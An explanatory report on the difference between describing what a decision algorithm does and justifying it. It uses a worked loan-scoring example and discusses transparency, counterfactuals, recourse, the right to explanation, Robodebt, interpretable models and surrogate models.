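# Descriptive explanations of algorithms: what an algorithm does, why it gave an output, and what would change it

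## What does a descriptive explanation of an algorithm say?

A descriptive explanation of an algorithm describes what the algorithm does, why it gave a certain output, or what it would do if something changed. Anyone with enough access to the algorithm can check whether the explanation is true. A justification instead gives reasons why a rule or decision is right, lawful or acceptable.

People usually want these explanations because of a decision about someone. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant can ask what the software does with applications in general, why it rejected this one, and what would happen if something were different. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) found that existing explanation methods fall into much the same groups. They matched each method to the questions it can answer, then took the list to 20 design practitioners at IBM.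 Methods that describe a whole model mainly answer "how" questions, and methods that describe a single prediction answer "why" questions. Methods that vary the case answer "what if", "how to be that" (which changes would produce a different result) and "how to still be this" (which changes would keep the same result).

### A small loan rule

An invented rule, small enough to work out by hand, makes these questions concrete. It belongs to an automated decision system, meaning the whole chain that turns data about a case into a decision. At the centre of the chain sits a model, the part that computes an output from inputs. An input is one item of information that the model receives about a case; much of the technical literature uses the word "feature" for it. This model has three inputs: monthly income, whether the applicant has held the same job for two years (a "stable job"), and the number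 of recent defaults, that is, debts the applicant failed to repay as agreed. Its output is a score:

- 2 points for every €100 of monthly income
- plus 10 points for a stable job
- minus 15 points for each recent default
- plus 10 more points if the job is stable and there is no recent default

The system then compares the score with a threshold, the lowest score that earns a loan. The threshold is 40.

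Ana earns €1,800 a month, has a stable job and has one recent default. Her score is 36 + 10 − 15 = 31, nine points short, and the bank refuses the loan.

The last line of the rule matters more than it seems to. Without the default, Ana would have 36 + 10 + 10 = 56 points, so the default lowers her score by 25 points, not 15. For an applicant without a stable job, the same default lowers the score by 15. Even in a rule of four lines, the effect of a default depends on whether the applicant has a stable job.

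A person may have set these numbers by hand, or a program may have learned them from records of past loans by searching for the values that best separate the loans people repaid from the loans they did not. The descriptive questions are the same either way, but a learned rule is often harder to describe. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher of science Creel points out that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the procedure that guides the learning and the rule it produces. A bank can understand the learning procedure thoroughly and still be unable to state the rule.

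Real lenders already use learned rules. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks that use AI. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that for credit scoring these banks mainly use models built from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. None of the banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, which makes the models easier to describe because they stay the same between updates. The sample is small, and the banks were reporting on themselves.

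In most of these banks, the model only supports a human decision, except for some small retail loans. The human's role varies widely. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), at some banks the "human in the loop" only explains the decision to customers who ask. Where a loan officer can overrule the score, an accurate explanation of the model may not fully explain the decision. Ana's bank has no such officer, so the score and the threshold determine the decision.

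### The whole rule, one case, and how much one can see

A global explanation describes an algorithm's behaviour over all cases, or over a stated range of them. "Anyone with a stable job, no recent default and at least €1,000 a month gets a loan" is a true global statement about the loan rule. A local explanation concerns the output for one case, such as Ana's 31. Someone can understand one case without understanding the rule. Creel gives an extreme example. If tracing a single path from input to output were enough for transparency, a program would count as transparent even if someone could follow only the path that leads straight to an error message.

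How much someone can explain also depends on their access to the system. Some people can see only its inputs and outputs, while others can also read the formula, the code or the learned numbers. An outsider who is allowed to submit test applications could start from Ana's data, raise the income by €50 at a time, and find that the refusals change to approval at €2,250. But if the bank doubled every number in the rule, including the threshold, its decisions would stay the same, so the outsider could not tell the two versions apart however many applications they submitted. An engineer who has to maintain the system has reason to care about that difference, though Ana does not.

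Creel distinguishes three meanings of seeing "inside" a system. One is functional transparency, which is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole program follows. For the loan system, that means knowing the four lines and the threshold, which is enough to work out Ana's 31 by hand.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Many different programs can implement the same algorithm, and a program can depart from it without anyone noticing. Suppose the loan program divides income by 100 and drops the remainder. Ana's score doesn't change, because her €1,800 divides evenly. But an applicant with €2,250, a stable job and one default scores 44 + 10 − 15 = 39 and is refused, while the rule as written gives 40 and a loan. Errors like this survive in software that experts use every day. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project,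 found coding errors unknown to their field by running the same model through two standard software packages and comparing the results.

Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. In Creel's hardware example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data stored on a balloon-borne telescope by flipping single bits. In Ana's case, the problem is more likely to be in the data. The default on file may belong to somebody else with the same name, and studying the formula or the code could not reveal that.

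Creel argues that a person can have any one of these forms of knowledge without the others. For example, the bank could print its formula on every loan application and still be unable to say why Ana scored 31, if it kept no copy of the inputs it used.

### What an explanation has to answer

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) uses a working definition that lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists wrote together. It defines an explanation as a description, which people can interpret, of how a decision-maker went from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. The explanation should let an observer determine how far a given input was "determinative or influential". To do so, it has to answer at least one of three questions.

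- *What were the main factors in the decision?* For Ana, income brought 36 points and the stable job 10, while the default took away 15 and blocked the extra 10.
- *Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?* Without the default, yes: 56 points and a loan. Without the stable job, no: the score falls to 21, and the answer was a refusal anyway. So job stability influenced Ana's score but did not determine the outcome.
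- *Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or different-looking cases the same one?* Ben has Ana's income and a stable job but no default, and the bank approves his loan at 56. The default accounts for the whole gap.

This definition covers only explanations of single decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues exclude general accounts of a system's rules, which they compare to explaining how to bake a cake. Descriptive explanations include both general accounts and explanations of single decisions.

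They also argue that explaining a decision does not require tracing the flow of bits through the machine. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can resubmit the application with only the race changed and see whether the outcome changes. The lender does not have to reveal its trade secrets. But they also note that a system can reconstruct a sensitive attribute from other data, such as shopping patterns. A test that changes only the recorded race would miss this.

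Which true answer a person needs depends on what they want to know. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed research in philosophy and psychology and concluded that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. If Ana wants to know why the bank refused her loan rather than approving it, the answer is the nine missing points. If she wants to know why Ben got a loan and she did not, the answer is the default. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, add that some true replies explain nothing. Telling a refused applicant that the algorithm returned a "no" is about as helpful as telling a child who wants more sweets "because I said so".

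Besold and Uckelman also argue that a practical explanation need not be strictly true, so long as it approximates the truth. That is reasonable for everyday talk, but with a descriptive explanation somebody has to check how far it strays from the truth. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it is true of the algorithm, not just plausible or helpful. "This bank does not lend to people with a recent default" would seem plausible to Ana, and it might even spare her a second futile application. But it is false, because €2,250 a month is enough for someone with one default and a stable job.

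### Seeing, doing and imagining

Different claims about an algorithm need different evidence. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives one question for each level: does A correlate with B, does changing A change B, and, for this input, would changing A have changed B? Evidence that answers a question at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next.

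Suppose a consumer group collects thousands of the bank's decisions and finds that it refuses tenants more often than home-owners. This association is real, but the loan rule has no input for housing. Tenants may earn less. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example, an algorithm that takes two inputs and outputs a copy of one of them. If the two inputs always agree in the data, the unused input predicts the output perfectly even though changing it has no effect on the output.

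To intervene is to set something to a chosen value and see what happens. The consumer group could submit every application twice, once with a default and once without, and count the approvals each way. Comparing the counts would show how much a default matters across applicants, but not whether it mattered for Ana, since some applicants get the same answer either way.

Whether the bank would have approved Ana's own application without the default is a counterfactual question, the hardest level of Pearl's hierarchy. In medicine such questions are very hard because, as Pearl notes, nobody can go back to patients who took a drug and see how they would have done without it. For a computer program, they are nearly the easiest to answer. If the bank has the same version of the program and the same stored inputs, and no element of chance is involved, it can enter zero defaults, run the program again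 and read off 56. AI systems do not store information about their decisions automatically, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues want designers to build the storage in. Rerunning the program shows only what the program would have done, not how Ana's finances would have gone if she had never defaulted.

### Three things that can change

The question "What would happen if something changed?" is incomplete until it is clear whether the change is to the data entered, the applicant's circumstances or the algorithm.

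Changing the data entered means putting a different value into the model and changing nothing else. Janzing and colleagues formally separate the true features of a person or object from the values entered into the algorithm. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) makes the same distinction, and uses "intervening on a feature" to mean only changing the model's input. If the default recorded for Ana belongs to a stranger and the bank deletes it, her score rises to 56 and she gets the loan, though nothing in her life has changed.

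Changing the applicant's circumstances is more complicated, because one change can bring others. Suppose Ana finds a new job at €2,300 a month. Changing only the income in the calculation from 1,800 to 2,300 gives 46 + 10 − 15 = 41, an approval. But a new job doesn't count as stable under the rule, so when Ana applies she gets 46 − 15 = 31, the same score as before.

The side effects can also help. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times the bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. If only the salary changes, it has to reach $100,000. But if the applicant saves 30% of any income, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to $225,000. Karimi and colleagues conclude that advice on recourse,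 meaning actions that would actually get a person a different decision, has to be based on a model of what each action does in the world.

What would have happened if someone had acted differently can differ from what will happen if they act that way now. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes a student who fails an exam, is advised to attend office hours, ignores the advice and sits the exam again. The second score may still differ from the first, because unrecorded conditions can change between the two sittings.

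Changing the algorithm can change the output even when the person and the data stay the same. If the bank lowers its threshold to 30, Ana gets her loan with the same 31 points. If it instead removes the extra 10 points for a stable job with no default, nothing changes for Ana because she never had them, but some other applicants lose their loans.

One of these changes can also cause another. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines what happens when refused applicants act on the advice they receive and the lender then updates its model. In some settings, their actions shift the line between approval and refusal, so advice that was correct when the lender gave it no longer holds.

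## How does describing a decision differ from justifying it?

Computer programs could describe their own decisions long before banks used machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It worked through several hundred if-then rules that the researchers had written with specialists. When MYCIN asked for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After it reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see which rules had led to it. These answers were faithful because the program displayed the same rules it ran on.

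William Clancey tried to turn MYCIN into a program for teaching medical students and found that its rules alone were not enough. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth for life, but MYCIN did not include this reason. Clancey argued in 1983 that a doctor who knows only the rule can follow it but cannot tell when to break it, for example when a child might die without the drug.

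William Swartout raised the same problem in the same year, with a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Programmers need medical reasons to write such a program, but the program can run without them, so the reasons never get into the code. Swartout built XPLAIN, which generated the advice program from a store of medical facts and principles and recorded which ones led to each step. A doctor could then learn that the program lowers the dose when a patient's calcium is high because calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely.

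Even a record like this does not settle whether a rule is right. Tetracycline stains teeth, but whether the staining is bad enough to rule out the drug is a judgement rather than a medical fact. Similarly, Ana's bank can show that her default lowered her score by 25 points. To defend the 25 points, it would need evidence about who repays loans and a view about how much risk a lender should accept before turning someone away.

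### Causes, motives and good reasons

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021) distinguishes three kinds of explanation that someone might want when they ask "Why did you do that?" An intentional explanation gives the reasons a person acted on. A causal explanation gives whatever brought the action about, which may not be a reason. If Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness is a cause but not a motive. A normative explanation gives the considerations in favour of the action.

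If a manager at Ana's bank set the threshold at 40 to meet a target for bad loans, that would be an intentional explanation of the threshold. Ana's recorded default is part of the causal explanation of her 31 points. If people with a recent default repay less often, that helps justify deducting points, whatever the manager intended.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) relies on a similar distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which show that the act is right or sensible. In its example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting any patient at risk. Courts often care only about normative reasons. An appeals judge normally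 asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually moved the trial judge, although Babic and colleagues grant that evidence of a bribe would matter.

One paper concludes that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation. But its own examples suggest that people need both. In one, a transparent algorithm for allocating organs weighs all the proper factors, except that it also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. The example shows, as intended, that understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it. But nobody could object to the sports-car rule without a true description of the algorithm.

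Babic and colleagues also give the example of a queue for kidneys in which 50 older white patients in poor health are all ahead of 50 younger black patients in good health. They find this order very hard to justify, but they allow that someone might try to defend it if a coin flip had decided each place. Whether coin flips decided the order is a descriptive question, and the defence fails if they did not.

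### Understanding and acceptance

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanation from justification by purpose. An explanation recounts what actually happened in the decision process so that the recipient understands it. A justification offers reasons that the recipient could find reasonable, so that they accept the decision as legitimate. A bank explains its decision when it tells an applicant "your income is below our threshold." It begins to justify the decision if it adds that the threshold protects borrowers from debts they could not afford.

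A justification aims to get a decision accepted, so it may have little to do with what drove the decision. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it wants to support the local economy, but its real aim may be to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. An honest company can also defend its software by citing a norm that the designers didn't have in mind, as long as the software complies with it. That can be a good justification, but it would be a false account of why the designers built the software that way.

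The case study is university admission in France. Since 2018, school-leavers have applied through Parcoursup, a national platform that uses a matching algorithm. Universities and individual departments set their own criteria, and some select candidates by hand while others use local algorithms. The platform's help service focuses on the design of the national algorithm. Even with an accurate account of that algorithm, a rejected applicant would not know how a particular law faculty had assessed their application.

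The attempts at justification are no more successful. The authorities argue that Parcoursup complies with the law, but most rejected applicants do not dispute that. They believe a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. There are about 23,000 formal appeals a year, and a single department can receive another 500 to 1,000 requests, which staff often answer with standard letters.

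A justification can hide the facts, as in admission to master's courses, which runs through a separate platform. Tajouri and colleagues take this example from *Contester Parcoursup* (2024), by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie. According to the book, the regulations forbid selection by grades, but the director of one law programme said that grades decide in practice. The platform tells rejected candidates that their level was "satisfactory" and that those admitted were "excellent". A candidate who wanted to become a notary, and had done internships in the profession, could not learn from this whether anyone had considered them.

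Tajouri and colleagues think real dialogue between universities and applicants would work best, but they did not test this on applicants. Applicants' acceptance would be the wrong test for a descriptive explanation anyway, since Ana might accept a false account of why she was refused or reject a true one.

### Traces, histories and reassurance

*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) uses "descriptive" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a step-by-step trace of what a program did, like those programmers keep in log files. The paper calls an explanation "logical" if it shows why the program performed each step, and "argumentative" if it gives the data and the procedure that together produced the output. Its example of an argumentative explanation is an election, where the result depends on both the votes and the method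 of counting them. For Ana, the trace would list every operation the program performed on her data, and the argumentative explanation would give her three inputs, the four-line rule and the threshold. All three kinds of explanation are descriptive in this report's broader sense, because someone can check them against the algorithm and none of them defends the rule.

Explaining where a rule came from is different from describing what it does or justifying it. A bank may have learned how heavily to penalise a default from ten-year-old loan records, or copied the penalty from a competitor. Even an accurate history may not show what the rule does today, especially if someone has changed the program since. It also doesn't show whether the rule is sound, although it can give reasons for suspicion. For example, if the old records come from a recession, defaults may have meant something different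 then.

Reassurance is even further from description than justification is. "We treat every application with care" does not describe how the score works, so Ana could not check it against the algorithm. Experiments can test whether true explanations also reassure people.

### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations, and that description alone would not satisfy that right. Her argument applies to bureaucracies as well as algorithms.

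1. A right restricts what decision-makers may do. To justify the restriction, it must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and come at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject.
2. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". This means being able to represent their interests to those who make the rules, to plan their lives around the rules, and to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.
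3. The interest is weighty when an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it.
4. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten the interest.
5. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
6. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

If all of this is right, people can demand explanations from such institutions, and the institutions have a duty to give them.

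Premise 3 depends on what makes power legitimate. It is widely accepted, for example, that a state may punish people only if they had a chance to obey the law, and they have no such chance if they cannot find out what the law is.

The fifth premise is easier to doubt, because evidence that something went wrong might seem enough. Vredenburgh defends the premise with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected each time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. But Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have seen that the test was open to challenge unless someone had told them why employers thought it relevant to the job. She therefore thinks that holding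 decision-makers to account requires normative explanations.

Reasons also help people have a say in the rules. When US agencies propose a new rule, they publish their reasons and invite comments. If an agency gave no reasons and just asked the public whether internet providers should treat all data equally, many people would not know what to consider.

An American judge sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after consulting an algorithm that rated him at high risk of reoffending. Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms* uses the case to illustrate Vredenburgh's view that describing a decision is not enough to justify it. Someone might explain the rating by citing Loomis's criminal record, but to justify it, they would also have to argue that a criminal record is a suitable basis for predicting reoffending.

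Vredenburgh thinks people need causal explanations to plan ahead. By this she means explanations of what produces outcomes, such as repayment, across a population, not of what made a model give Ana 31 points. She explicitly separates them from statements about how a model's output would change with its inputs. One advantage of her causal explanations is that they discourage gaming. If a university ranking counts sports facilities as a sign of student welfare, universities may build gyms without making students any better off. Advice about what actually improves welfare does not encourage this.

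However, a true claim about the population can mislead someone about the algorithm's rule. Moving to a better-paid job may make people in general more likely to repay, but Ana's new job at €2,300 a month would not change her score because it does not yet count as stable. Vredenburgh therefore wants causal explanations to include the relevant rules. So Ana needs a description of the algorithm even for planning.

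Premise 6 faces a dilemma. An explanation simple enough for most people to understand may be too crude to use, while one tailored to each person would be very expensive. In response, Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules and give people free access to experts who can help them use it. She compares these experts to welfare caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

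High-level rules provide what Creel calls functional transparency, but they would not reveal that a stranger's default had been recorded on Ana's file. An expert might think to check for this error, but could do so only if the bank shared the data it used. Vredenburgh's right to explanation would need to include access to that data to protect Ana from such a mistake.

### Teacher scores and Robodebt

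Vredenburgh's first real-life example is the evaluation of teachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009, officials began a school reform that included IMPACT, a teacher evaluation system that used a complex, proprietary model from Mathematica Policy Research. The city used the results to help decide whom to dismiss, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

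Bax was asking for a justification, but she could hardly have assessed one without a description. To challenge a dismissal, a teacher would need to know how the model turned pupils' results into a score and whether the data were correct. Without that knowledge, the teacher could not argue about whether the score measured good teaching. A US federal judge took a similar view of a different system, used to rank teachers in Houston. According to Kirat and colleagues, the judge thought teachers could not exercise their right to due process without access to the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions, nearly all of which are descriptive.

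Vredenburgh's other main example is Robodebt, Australia's automated search for welfare overpayments. The system took a person's reported annual income, spread it evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the benefits they had received. This works for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits have seasonal or irregular jobs.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, and claims benefits in the other 13. Averaging the year's income gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those without work. The system then infers that the person was overpaid and issues a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see the mistake and correct it without knowing the details of how the system had handled their own case.

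Vredenburgh writes that the system divided annual income by 24, the number of fortnights in a year, but a year has 26. The error matters because the two figures imply different faults in the system. Dividing by 24 would have overstated even steady incomes, so someone earning A$1,000 every fortnight would have appeared to earn about A$1,083. Dividing by 26 gives the right figure for steady earners, and the fault lies in assuming that everyone earns steadily.

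Vredenburgh uses Robodebt to show that explanations in terms of general rules can help people hold a government to account. The example also suggests that people can sometimes contest a decision without being given a justification. Claimants did not need the government's reasons for averaging, because once they knew the method, they could check it against their own payslips. Behm, by contrast, needed to know why employers thought the test relevant. How much justification people need to contest a decision seems to depend on whether they already know enough to spot what is wrong with it.

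### Do automated systems have reasons to give?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that people have good grounds for wanting explanations but doubts that automated systems can supply them. Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage and names the applicant's short loan history as the deciding factor. The applicant may still wonder why loan history counts. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might only correlate with wealth, arguably a less fair basis for a decision. To judge whether the basis is fair, the applicant needs a reason, and Taylor thinks it may not make sense to ask a program for its reasons, just as it makes no sense to blame a tree for dropping a branch on a car. The company that uses the program has reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

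Taylor is right that a program has no motives to reveal, but a justification does not need any. As Babic and colleagues argue, normative reasons do not depend on what moved the decision-maker. A researcher can use the lender's records to investigate whether loan history predicts repayment, and whether it does so only because wealthier people have longer histories. No one needs to attribute reasons to the loan program to establish that Ana lost 25 points because of her default.

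Two of Taylor's other objections are harder to dismiss. The first is that in complex systems it may be impossible to say reliably which factors made a difference, which Taylor treats as an open empirical question. The second is that a right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone has demanded of bank managers or actuaries. Vredenburgh can reply that employment law, administrative law and credit law already require reasons for many decisions, so the burden must be tolerable in at least some settings.

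Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to condemn it, however it works. This approach makes sense for detecting patterns of harm, even in black boxes. It is much less useful to a person whose file contains a mistake, because a single error barely affects the overall figures. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well judging outcomes would serve all the purposes that explanations were supposed to serve.

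### The cost in accuracy

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, dispute the argument from self-advocacy to a general right to explanation. They argue that for people to use an explanation in their own defence, it must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. These requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where decision-makers, including human ones, have to discover the criteria because nobody can set them in advance. If requiring full explanations makes decisions systematically worse, the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right on its own. Cordasco and Véliz still think that people are sometimes owed such explanations, but on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

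Their objection is strongest where success is hard to define, as in choosing between research proposals. It is weaker against Ana's bank, which can write down its criteria and check whether people repay. Vredenburgh could also reply that an institution can use a complex model to decide and simpler rules to explain. But this is risky, because the simpler rules may not be faithful to the model. Vredenburgh herself discusses the worry that a misleading simplification could give people an illusion of understanding and leave more room for unfair decisions. Where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or grants entitlements, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply, even if this means some loss of accuracy.

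Part of that loss may be avoidable. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) proposes that AI should support human decision-makers rather than largely replace them, since people can then explain their decisions even if the AI is opaque. This would help only if those people made the decisions themselves. It would not help at the banks where, according to the ECB, the "human in the loop" merely explains the outcome to customers. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) is more sceptical, and argues that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

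### Publishing the design instead

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) argue for shifting attention from single decisions to the design of the system. They object that telling people which inputs mattered in their case assumes that those inputs ought to matter. They propose publishing the system's goals, how its designers made those goals measurable, how well the system performs, and proof that its operators apply it consistently.

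One example is a stadium that wants to use face recognition to keep out terrorists. The owners would state that the goals are to prevent attacks, treat people fairly and avoid too much disruption. The vendor would then explain how the system balances these goals. For example, the system might be designed to count letting in one terrorist as no worse than turning away one innocent fan, with fairness defined as equal error rates across legally defined racial and gender groups. The vendor would also publish the actual error rates and describe the data behind them. Critics could then challenge each specific choice. A security expert could object that letting in a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan.

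In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk also wants public justifications for whole systems, out of concern about power. If a child-protection algorithm told parents what they had to change to keep their child, most would feel forced to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. True information about how to get a better result would increase the state's control over their lives. Pamuk wants governments to defend such systems by standards that citizens have set through politics, so that citizens can contest the system itself.

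Much of what Loi and colleagues want to publish is descriptive. A stated error rate is either right or wrong, and so is the claim that the system gives equal weight to two kinds of mistake. These descriptions of the design and its results provide the facts that a public argument about justification needs. Some would be hard to get. Ana's bank could easily count the borrowers who failed to repay, but it cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

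Loi and colleagues also argue that good design can justify individual decisions that turn out to be wrong. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they treat an algorithm like a public institution. If its goals are justified, it achieves them well enough and its operators apply it consistently, then they consider its decisions just, even though some of its predictions will be mistaken. They compare this with a hospital that allocates a scarce treatment by lottery. The lottery is fair only if staff do not bypass it for the head physician's son.

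This is a reasonable defence of errors that nobody could reasonably have avoided, but it does not cover the stranger's default on Ana's file. The bank could publish its goals and error rates, apply the same rule to everyone and still refuse her because of a mistake it could have corrected in minutes. Someone would have to look at the inputs for her case to find that mistake.

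## How can one describe what an algorithm does as a whole?

Even if Ana's bank published its entire program, most people would not know who gets a loan. They would have to combine two lines of the rule to see that Ana's default lowers her score by 25 points. The weights are also hard to compare because one is in points per €100 and another is in points per default. A patient reader can work all this out for the loan rule, which has only four lines, but a longer program would be harder.

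The rule is easier to use as a table of minimum monthly incomes:

| Recent defaults | Stable job | No stable job |
|---|---|---|
| None | €1,000 | €2,000 |
| One | €2,250 | €2,750 |

An applicant with a stable job and one default has 10 − 15 = −5 points before income, so they need 45 points from income, which takes €2,250 at 2 points per €100. Each further default adds €750 in both columns. For these four groups the table is complete, because it gives the same decision as the formula for every applicant. The table also makes it easy to see that a first default raises the minimum by €1,250 for people with a stable job, but by only €750 for people without one. However, it leaves out the score, so applicants would need more than the table if the bank also used scores to set interest rates.

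The source code of a learned model may contain almost nothing about the rule the model follows. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and what the network does depends on learned numbers called weights, often millions of them. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, argues that a full explanation also has to cover what the designers trained the model to predict. In one example, a hiring algorithm rejects Nora, a competent applicant. Its designers may have defined a good employee as one likely to stay a long time, and Nora could not discover that by reading the weights.

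Simple, hand-written algorithms need explaining too. Pégny (2020), in *The Relations Between Pedagogical and Scientific Explanations of Algorithms*, studied several that the French administration uses, including the calculation of the housing tax and a score for allocating donated hearts. Pégny found that difficulties appear early even in very simple cases, and argues that describing how outputs depend on inputs can often answer people's questions without going through the steps in between. The table of minimum incomes describes the loan rule in this way.

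### Models built to be read

A bank can avoid some of this work by choosing a model that people can read, such as a scorecard, a small decision tree or a rule list. A scorecard adds up points, as most of the loan rule does. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case decides it.

The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS learned it from data by looking for the list with the lowest value of

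share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without testing them. On records from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute.

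Rudin's scorecard for arrest within three years of release is about as short. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. Two more lines cover other prior arrests. A total of 1 point means a 50% risk, and 2 points mean 73.1%.

Rudin argues that organisations should use models like these for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One reason is that people often need to combine a score with facts that are not in the database. COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, does not take into account how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the formula would see this and could allow for it.

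Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well on data with meaningful inputs, such as income or number of arrests. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team much more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed faulty data and false assumptions that they could then correct.

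*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) cites six studies to show that readable models match black boxes at predicting reoffending. Rudin co-wrote five of them, which is a reason to look for evidence from other researchers. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models, which people can read as one curve per input, with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

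None of this guarantees that a readable model will be as accurate as a black box in a given case. For a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more mistakes. Readable models also take more expertise to build, as Rudin acknowledges, and "readable" is harder to define for images, where a single input is one pixel. Companies have a commercial reason to resist readable models, since few customers would pay for each use of a three-line rule. Rudin therefore suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable models perform on the same task. This seems easier to defend, because it would produce evidence about any loss of accuracy in each case without assuming the answer.

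### Imitating a model with a simpler one

When a model is too complicated to read, or its owner keeps it secret, researchers often fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. A global surrogate imitates the model over a whole population. (Local surrogates, such as those that the method LIME produces, imitate it only around one case.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of cases.
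2. Run the original model on each case and record its output.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that predicts those outputs.
4. Count how often the two models agree, preferably on new cases.

The simple model learns to predict what the bank decides, not who repays.

Suppose 100 people apply to Ana's bank, and 30 of them have a recent default. A researcher who cannot see the loan rule fits the simplest possible decision tree and gets "refuse anyone with a default, and lend to everyone else."

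| | Bank lends | Bank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Default (surrogate refuses) | 6 | 24 |
| No default (surrogate lends) | 60 | 10 |

The surrogate agrees with the bank in 24 + 60 = 84 cases and is wrong about the other 16 people. Six of them have a default but earn enough to get a loan anyway, and ten have no default but earn too little. The 84% agreement is only a modest improvement on a rule that lends to everyone, which would agree with the bank in 66 cases. The surrogate is less accurate for the people most likely to want an explanation, since it predicts a loan for ten of the 34 applicants the bank refuses, nearly a third.

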